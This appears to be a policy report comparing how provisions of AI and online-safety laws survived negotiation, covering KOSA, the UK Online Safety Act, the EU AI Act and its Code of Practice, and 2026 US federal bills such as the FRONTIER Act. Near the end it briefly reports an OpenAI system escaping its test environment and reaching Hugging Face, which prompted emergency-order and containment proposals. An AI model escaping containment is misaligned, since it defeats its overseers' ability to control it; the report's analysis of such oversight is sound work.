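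Legislative habit may explain some of the rest. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that Washington state had already used the same kind of private right in its health privacy law, the My Health My Data Act. Oregon and Washington also built on California's chatbot law, so the three states' laws are closer to one decision that spread than to three independent tests.

None of this helps a frontier bill much, because its duties concern rare events with very large damages and its likely defendants are few and well organized. A sponsor could borrow the approach by allowing suits for fixed damages over specific failures, such as not publishing a safety framework. But if no disaster followed, it is hard to say who would have the injury required to sue.

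### The Kids Online Safety Act

The US Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) tests whether wide public support can protect a duty of care. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced it in February 2022. It would require social media and other platforms to take reasonable care to prevent specified harms to minors.

In February 2024, the sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act narrowed its duty of care. They tied the duty more closely to platform design, such as features that encourage compulsive use, and left its enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission alone. LGBT groups had feared that state attorneys general would use the duty to suppress material about sexuality and gender. After the change, several of them dropped their opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 that July.

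The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) stalled in the House, where Republicans rewrote it at least three times over two years to make it more acceptable to their own members and safer from legal challenge, according to The Washington Times (2026). A House committee approved a broader package, the KIDS Act, in March 2026. Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill* reports that the package's version of KOSA left out the duty of care and added language to limit how the section could be read.

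The committee's Republican chair and senior Democrat then agreed on new text (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). The House passed it 267 to 117 on June 29, still without the duty of care.

The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) compares the two versions. The Senate version would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature", while the House version would require them to have and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures that address" the listed harms.

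Suppose a video app plays clips all night to a 13-year-old, even though its engineers follow the company's sensible written policy on sleep. Under the House version, the company would have a fair defense because it had a reasonable policy and enforced it. Under the Senate version, a court would ask whether a careful designer would have built the feature that way. The House wording is still stronger than a duty to publish, since a court could find a policy unreasonable. The House change is therefore better coded as "diluted" than "removed", although the bill's Senate sponsors say the House stripped the duty out.

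The House version also has features that child safety advocates would want in a final law. Under KOSA and several other parts of the package, a platform counts as knowing that a user is a minor if it "should have known". Under other parts, a court would probably require proof that the company deliberately avoided finding out. The bill would leave stricter state laws in force and preserve existing injury and product liability suits. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce it.

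Blumenthal and Blackburn rejected the House version as "hollow reforms" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, which says their own bill has 75 co-sponsors. Other key senators also thought the House bill had little chance in its current form, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously on August 5 (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The package still called for "reasonable care" (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026).

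*Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the two chambers had not settled their differences by mid-November, and that senators hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defense bill. That would put the child safety measures in a bill that Congress passes nearly every year, but it could also favor the weaker wording, because negotiators with a deadline may prefer text that the House has already accepted.

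Grieving families, heavy press coverage and support from both parties have kept KOSA's duty of care alive in the Senate for more than four years, but the House has not yet passed it. This fits Tsebelis's theory better than a simple version of Culpepper's, because public attention can change what most legislators want, but one chamber's leaders can still refuse to hold a vote on the stronger text.

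### The UK Online Safety Act

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 allows a comparison within one law, because it began with separate duties toward adults and children. The bill that the government introduced in March 2022 would have required the largest platforms to assess the risk to adults from certain legal but harmful content and to state in their terms of service how they would treat it. A platform could have chosen to leave the content up, so this was closer to an assessment and disclosure duty than to a duty of care.

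The government dropped the adult duties in November 2022, after critics, including prominent members of the governing Conservative Party, argued that platforms would remove lawful speech to be safe. It replaced them with tools that let adults filter out some kinds of content, and kept a requirement that large platforms apply their own terms of service consistently. Amendments in the House of Lords later added a narrower assessment of how likely adults are to encounter the content that the tools cover.

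The duties to children survived and became stronger. Platforms must take proportionate measures to protect children from content such as material that promotes suicide. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In January 2023, after nearly 50 Conservative members of Parliament threatened to rebel, ministers agreed to add criminal penalties for senior managers in some cases where a company defies Ofcom over child safety.

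Identifiable victims probably made some of the difference. Ian Russell, whose 14-year-old daughter Molly died in 2017, had campaigned for the law for years. In September 2022, two months before the government dropped the adult duties, a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. But the free speech objection was also much weaker against the child duties than against the adult ones, so we cannot use the UK case to separate the effect of sympathetic victims from that of a weaker opposing argument.

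This law complicates the prediction that disclosure survives and open-ended duties do not, because its open-ended duty to children survived while a fairly mild duty about adults did not. Frontier bills mostly concern dangerous capabilities and security, so they are less exposed to the objection that ended the adult duties. They would become more exposed if sponsors extended them to persuasion or misinformation.

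### Survival counts

The next table combines these cases with the frontier laws. It includes only provisions that appeared in an earlier version of a measure that became law, and it counts the UK's duties to adults and children separately. It omits KOSA because the bill is still pending.

| Provision | Cases | Survived at least in part | Survived intact or stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | RAISE, Colorado, UK (children) | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
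| Company's own assessment | Colorado, UK (children), UK (adults) | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Third-party audit | SB 53, RAISE, SB 243, SB 315 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Incident reporting | SB 53, RAISE, Colorado | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Notice, explanation and appeal | Colorado | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Private suits | SB 243, Illinois biometric law | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Private suits look like the safest provision in the table, yet none of the nineteen privacy laws includes a general right to sue. Sponsors usually leave private suits out of the first draft, and bills that include them often fail, as Vermont's did. The few rights to sue that become law are those that faced unusually little opposition, so their later survival is weak evidence of a new one's chances.

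The table also depends on which cases are easy to recall. Colorado's law is famous among AI lawyers because the state repealed it. Suppose ten states had enacted a duty of care and three had repealed it. A researcher who found all three repeals through news stories, but only one of the seven surviving laws, would put the survival rate at 25 percent instead of the true 70 percent. Vermont enacted a children's design law with a duty of care in 2025, and a search for repeals and vetoes would miss it. Illinois's SB 315 appears in the table only for its audits, because legislators argued about them most.

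A better sample would come from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every AI bill introduced in ten states in one year. For chatbot bills, Gluck and Fryc's tracker is a partial substitute because it lists nine inactive bills alongside the 16 enacted laws. But it includes only bills that passed at least one chamber, so it omits any that died in committee because they included a right to sue.

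## How European AI rules changed in negotiation and after enactment

The European Union's rules for frontier AI became law more than a year before California's, and the EU has since amended the act that contains them. Its record therefore includes amendment after enactment, a stage that the American frontier laws have barely reached.

### From Parliament's position to the final AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. It banned a few uses and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Council later proposed applying the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, as *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes. Parliament wanted separate duties for what it called foundation models. It adopted its position in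 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The duties Parliament proposed covered every foundation model, including free and open-source ones. According to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), developers would have had to identify and mitigate risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to register each model in an EU database and design it for adequate "predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity", a requirement that resembled a duty of care.

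Spain, which chaired the Council in late 2023, proposed two tiers instead, with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. The stricter rules would have required adversarial testing before release and external audits afterward, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). On November 9, France, Germany and Italy turned against the plan at a Council working group, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, particularly France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

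Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only compulsory element would have been a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities, limits and test results. Governments could have introduced sanctions only after an observation period, repeated uncorrected breaches and an impact assessment.

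Not all smaller companies sided with Mistral. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research center that proposed its own compromise, reported that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted requirements for foundation models. The alliance's members mostly build on other companies' models, so they had reason to fear that they would have to take on any duty removed from the developers.

The December 2023 deal kept the two tiers. Some governments were unhappy with it and discussed reopening the talks, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have about 47 percent, so they needed one more government, but no blocking group formed.

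Under the final Act, developers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) listed eight models that met this criterion according to outside estimates, including one from Mistral.

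The table codes the changes from Parliament's position to the final text.

| Provision | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | All models | Models with systemic risk | Diluted |
| Safe design | Several qualities, all models | Cybersecurity, models with systemic risk | Diluted |
| Data governance | Check training data for bias | Document such checks | Removed (disclosure only) |
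| Energy use | Follow standards to reduce it | Document it | Removed (disclosure only) |
| Technical documentation | All models | Not open models without systemic risk | Diluted |
| Public registration | All models | None | Removed |
| Training-data summary | Copyrighted data, generative models | All training content, all models | Strengthened |
| Incident reporting | None | Models with systemic risk | Added |
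| Maximum fine | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million | 3% or €15 million | Strengthened |

Five of Parliament's eight provisions (63 percent) survived at least in part, and two of those survived intact or stronger. The 63 percent is close to the 57 percent for SB 53 and RAISE, where none survived intact or stronger. Compared with the Commission's 2021 proposal, however, every provision in the table that became law was an addition.

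The larger fines are the clearest difference from the American record. The maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover rose from €200 million to €300 million during the negotiations, while California later cut its cap to $1 million per violation.

The prediction that transparency provisions survive held up less well for public disclosure. Stanford CRFM had identified transparency as common ground among the negotiators, and most of the final requirements are disclosures. But as Bommasani and colleagues point out, nearly all the information goes to governments or to companies that use the model. The training-data summary is the only disclosure specific to general-purpose models that developers must make to the public. The negotiators also left out access for third-party auditors.

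### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are brief, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, chose independent experts to write it. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on July 10, 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show compliance another way.

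Negotiators left external evaluation out of the law in 2023, but it returned within two years in the Code, which is voluntary. The Code's first draft described independent assessment in general terms. The third committed signatories to an outside assessment before releasing a model with systemic risk, unless the model qualified as sufficiently safe. The final text kept the commitment with two exceptions. One covers companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator, which could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. Audits returned in a similar way in Illinois after California and New York had dropped them.

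The list of risks that every signatory must assess became shorter. The first draft had six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, automated research was no longer a separate item and discrimination was on a list of risks that companies could consider. The final Code requires signatories to assess the remaining four and to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This made some of what was optional in the third draft mandatory again, but each company still decides whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk.

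Whistleblower protections also became weaker. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks. In the final version, non-retaliation is one of several signs of a "healthy risk culture".

Incident reporting became more exact than in the Act, which requires reports "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for a first report:

| Incident | Deadline |
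|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A signatory whose weights are stolen therefore has to report the theft even if nobody is hurt. In California, the same theft counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

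Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral had fought binding rules two years earlier. It may have signed only because signing was by then easier than proving compliance with the Act without the Code's help.

The Commission also issued guidelines on which models the Act covers. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that they partly answered companies' complaints about the regulatory burden. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this reading and ambiguities in the Act itself leave out ESM3, a model that designs proteins and could lower barriers to making biological weapons.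 The guidelines are not binding, but a forecaster who compared only the legal texts would miss their effect on the Act's scope.

### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk duties had begun, the Commission proposed changing them. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of those duties were originally due to begin.

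Duties for high-risk AI now begin on December 2, 2027, for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, sixteen months later than first planned. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028, a year later than first planned. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are missing technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on its own finding that standards were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favor of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

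The delay will permanently exempt some systems. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without ever meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Under the original schedule, only tools on the market before August 2026 would have been exempt in this way. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

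Parliament and the Council changed the Commission's proposal in both directions:

| Provision | Commission's proposal | Final text | Change from the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Begin after standards are ready | Fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 | Delayed |
| Staff training in AI | End the duty on companies | Companies must support training, with no set level | Diluted |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Six more months for existing systems | Four more months | Delayed |
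| AI-made sexual images without consent | No ban | Ban from December 2, 2026 | Added |
| AI Office supervision | Wider, where one company makes both model and system | Also covers companies in the same group | Strengthened |

The new ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Cuatrecasas reports that the Council put it in its negotiating position in March 2026 while Parliament was adding an equivalent, whereas Lewis Silkin (2026) credits Parliament. The Commission's proposal did not include it. A few months earlier, xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualized images of real people, and the scandal probably helped bring about the ban. Victims could describe what had happened to them, as parents did in the American debates over chatbots.

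The ban's wording resembles a duty of care. A provider can violate it without intending its system to make such images, if the images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators added this open-ended standard and its severe penalties to a law whose stated purpose was simplification, though the ban covers a much narrower harm than those SB 1047 addressed.

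The AI Office gained exclusive supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on GPT-6.2, the AI Office would supervise it, while a startup selling a similar tool built on the same model would answer to a national authority. The office can inspect premises, order access to systems, appoint outside auditors and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €10 billion. This increases enforcement power at EU level, but large companies may also prefer one regulator to 27.

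The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models, but it removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice. Formal approval could have given the Code general validity across the EU. These duties may have escaped the delay partly because they had applied since August 2025 and leading companies had already organized themselves around the Code. The high-risk duties had not yet begun, and companies lacked the standards they needed to comply. Colorado's duties were also easy to change before they began.

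### Two failed liability rules

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Normally, a claimant has to prove that the company was at fault and that its fault caused the harm. Causation is hard to prove when nobody can explain the system's output. Suppose a hiring tool rejects a qualified applicant after its maker skipped a legally required check for bias. The directive would have let a court presume, in some cases, that skipping the check led to the rejection, unless the maker showed otherwise. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

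The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The proposal failed even though it would have helped private suits only fairly modestly, without creating a new duty or fixed damages for each violation.

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) also lost its common EU liability rule. This 2024 law requires large companies to find and address human rights and environmental harms in their operations and supply chains. The rule gave victims a right to compensation if a company's failure to do this harmed them. The Commission proposed removing the rule in February 2025, before any company had to comply with the law.

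The final amendments, adopted in February 2026, removed the common liability rule. Victims must now rely on each country's own liability law, although the Commission must review whether a common rule is needed. The amendments also raised the size threshold from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, ended the requirement for climate transition plans, and postponed compliance to July 2029. Companies that are still covered must look for harms, but this duty is now narrower.

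The EU did adopt one liability law, the revised Product Liability Directive, in 2024. It covers software, including AI, in products sold from December 9, 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was at fault. The directive updated rules dating from 1985, which would have stayed in force if opponents had blocked it. That may be why it passed when the AI Liability Directive did not. It would not help the rejected job applicant, however, because it does not cover the loss of a job opportunity.

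### The Commission's control over proposals

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal, and the Commission can usually withdraw one until the Council has adopted a position. When the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive, Axel Voss, Parliament's lead negotiator, objected but could not reintroduce the text himself. By contrast, Scott Wiener could introduce SB 53 within months of the veto of SB 1047.

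The same rule protects provisions after enactment. If majorities in Parliament and the Council wanted to repeal the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, they would still need the Commission to propose it. In Tsebelis's terms, the Commission is an additional veto player that can keep a subject off the agenda. The protection lasts only as long as the Commission wants to keep the law. After the Commission proposed simplification in 2025, the high-risk duties and the CSDDD both changed within about a year.

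But the Commission does not control a proposal once talks begin. Parliament and the Council used the AI Omnibus to add a ban and to keep the training duty that the Commission wanted to end. Reopening a law therefore carries some risk for companies that want it weakened. A forecaster should estimate separately whether the Commission will reopen a law and what Parliament and the Council will do with it.

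### Comparison with the American record

These cases suggest that liability provisions are the most fragile, followed by assessments, and that transparency provisions are the most durable. The American evidence matches this ranking well on liability. The EU abandoned two rules that would have helped private claimants, and American legislators left private suits out of the frontier laws and nearly all the comprehensive privacy laws. In both places, ordinary injury or product liability law still applies.

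Assessment requirements have survived better in the EU than in Colorado, which removed its impact assessments. The EU postponed assessments for high-risk systems but kept them for the most capable models. Legislators in both Europe and the United States objected to the burden on ordinary companies that use AI. Assessment requirements seem more likely to survive when they apply to a few frontier developers, which already test their models.

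Transparency is the most durable provision in Europe only if confidential reports to a regulator count as transparency. The American state laws require developers to publish their safety frameworks, but the EU's Code requires a public summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The difference may come from who enforces the rules. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself, so it depends less on publication. California's law created no comparable regulator, so journalists, researchers and rival companies must do more of the checking.

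## The federal bills of 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law, but its members wrote several competing drafts in 2026. Most of them involve a trade. The Trump administration and many AI companies want Congress to preempt state AI laws, and legislators who want stricter safety rules can demand federal duties in return. Preemption now requires larger concessions than it did in 2025.

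### The executive order against state laws

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules in exchange. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. An attempt to preempt state AI laws through that year's defense bill also failed.

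President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that pursued the same goal without Congress. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed White House officials to propose a federal law overriding conflicting state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

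But an executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade courts to strike down each law, as it tried to do in Colorado. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Brennen's count supports this less clearly, since states had enacted slightly fewer AI laws by July 2026 than by July 2025. Still, New York and Illinois both completed their frontier laws after the order. The president therefore needs Congress if he wants lasting preemption, so legislators can ask for something in return.

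### The June draft

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and its subjects included workforce policy, cybersecurity and research. One section would have made employers disclose AI's role in mass layoffs, and another would have ordered a review of liquid cooling in data centers.

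The frontier safety rules would have applied mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft lists safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protections, and outside reviews of compliance and adequacy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would have licensed the reviewers. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

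In exchange, the draft would have overridden for three years every state law that specifically targeted AI model development. According to the same document, the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, meaning replace them with national versions. It would also have ended California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, with no federal substitute. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and existing injury law would have stayed in force.

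The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and the consumer group Public Knowledge also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026) describes how Trahan had to defend the draft against critics in her own party.

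### What changed by July

After seven weeks of feedback, the sponsors introduced a shorter bill in late July, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The table compares it with the June summary and omits changes in which companies count as "large".

| Provision | June draft | July bill | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it | Same | Intact |
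| Model report | With each new frontier model | Same | Intact |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Strengthened |
| Compliance audit | By a licensed verifier | By any qualified independent auditor | Diluted |
| Adequacy audit | All large developers | Very large developers only | Diluted |
| Whistleblower protection | Ban on retaliation, with double back pay | None | Removed |
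| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Intact |
| Emergency order | None | Secretary of Commerce can restrict a model | Added |
| Preemption | All laws aimed at model development, for three years | Three subjects, with no end date | Narrower but permanent |

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish model reports and report incidents. A "large" developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It needs a safety framework and an annual compliance audit. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, also need adequacy audits.

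The spending test reaches companies that invest heavily before they earn much. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have escaped the heavier duties in June but not in July. A developer with the same spending but no revenue would still escape them, because they apply only to developers that meet both tests. The Commerce Department can raise the thresholds by regulation but can't lower them. CSIS found only three models above the computing threshold in May, and if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to them.

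Incident reporting became stricter in one important respect than in any of the three states, because developers would have to report theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt.

The most surprising change is the loss of whistleblower protection, which would burden companies little. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That is a little too strong, because any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a safety incident to the Commerce Department. But the bill wouldn't stop a company from firing an employee who did.

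Committee jurisdiction may explain the removal better than lobbying does. The sponsors kept only the parts of the June draft related to commerce, and protection against retaliation is partly employment law. They also dropped the workforce sections. CAISI's legal status moved to a separate bill by Obernolte, which the House Science Committee approved in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Splitting a bill can make it easier to pass, but each piece then needs its own votes. The FRONTIER Act gives its powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and authorizes no budget apart from fees to cover the cost of registering large developers.

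### How safe is safe enough?

The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois law, including its ban on financial ties between auditor and developer. The adequacy audit has no equivalent in any state. A licensed verifier would examine a very large developer's framework and practices and report at least every six months to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time.

The verifier would judge whether the company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Read as a comparison of expected values, a model passes if

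*qB* > *pL*,

where *q* is the chance that the benefits occur, *B* is their value, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe and *L* is the loss it would cause. Take a model with a 90 percent chance of producing $100 billion in benefits and a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected benefit is $90 billion and the expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. On this reading, the more useful a model is, the more danger it may pose. A verifier could weigh deaths more heavily than dollars, but the definition doesn't require it.

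A company that fails its review also faces limited consequences. It must tell the verifier within 14 days what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to judge that response. The company can be fined for refusing access or failing to respond, but the bill sets no penalty for an inadequate framework alone. Commerce Department rules could make some corrections mandatory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. The bill therefore provides few means of forcing a company to fix a model that is inadequately protected but not imminently dangerous.

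The adequacy audits also lack a firm start date. They begin a year after the Commerce Department first licenses a verifier with the capacity to take on a client. The department must write licensing rules within 180 days of enactment but has no deadline for issuing the first license, so an administration that disliked the audits could delay them by being slow to license anyone.

### The emergency order

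The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding of imminent risk. The company could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. Anyone who willfully violated an order could face ten years in prison.

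Hearings and time limits were the expected way to weaken a power like this, and the July text included both from the start. But it also gave the government considerable advantages in court. Judges could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. They could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

In return, the bill would give companies a limit on federal intervention by making the emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer worried about sudden, unpredictable intervention might prefer a strong power with written limits to an undefined one.

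The bill appeared in the same week as news that an OpenAI system had escaped its test environment and reached the AI platform Hugging Face. One cosponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, cited the escape in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that other members introduced a separate bill to let the government shut down risky models. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section was already about 16 pages long by July 22, so the escape probably strengthened the case for the emergency power more than it inspired it. The escape did prompt at least one request to expand the bill. In August, another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add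 AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Narrower preemption without an end date

The sponsors describe the July preemption clause as narrower than June's, and it is narrower in subject matter, covering only disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. California's rule on training-data summaries and its whistleblower protection would probably survive. States might even be free to enact a duty of care, which is not one of the three subjects. The June version would have blocked one aimed at model development.

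The July clause is broader in time, however, because it has no end date. How much this matters depends on what states would otherwise do. Suppose state laws now have a strictness of 5 out of 10 and would become half a point stricter each year, while a federal ceiling would fix strictness at 6. Adding up the yearly differences over *T* years gives

federal gain = *T* − 0.25*T*².

The federal law is ahead by 0.75 after three years but behind by 15 after ten. If the states were never going to tighten their laws, the federal law would be ahead by 10 after ten years. A safety advocate could therefore reasonably accept a ceiling with a three-year limit and reject the same ceiling without one.

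The wording is also ambiguous. States could not adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. A court could read "new" as exempting laws already in force, although the sponsors' summary plainly contradicts that reading.

If the sponsors are right, preemption would start before the federal duties that replace the state ones. A bill enacted on July 1, 2027, would end state rules in the three areas that day. The federal system for receiving incident reports would be due by December 28, 2027, and large developers would have until July 1, 2028, to hire compliance auditors. Illinois's audit duty, which starts on January 1, 2028, would never take effect.

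The changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge moved from opposition to endorsement, according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases. Another release there quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted some flaws fixed. A sponsor's press releases naturally feature supporters. ARI thought the bill was better than the June draft but still objected to its preemption of state safeguards.

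### The Senate talks

Senate negotiators discussed a stronger package. According to a Reuters report described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the package would have imposed a duty of care on developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. In exchange, the package would have overridden state AI laws.

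Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, led the talks. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, publicly raised concerns on September 9. At that point the Senate bill still looked like the most likely vehicle for action in 2026, according to Gold (2026), *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

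By the end of September, the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Cantwell published her own framework on catastrophic risks.

The duty of care stands out because no state has managed to enact one for frontier models. The senators may have considered it a fair exchange for overriding state laws. But they published no text, and "with the goal of preventing" could require anything from a strict design standard to a written statement of intent. The House's rewrite of the Kids Online Safety Act shows how much can depend on such wording.

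None of the bipartisan drafts includes a general right to sue developers. The FRONTIER Act creates a private right of action only against a licensed verifier, and only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI products. A House Democrat released a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither proposal has become law.

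### Company positions and election money

Anthropic circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's draft would not have required evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government can act first and defend its decision afterward. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

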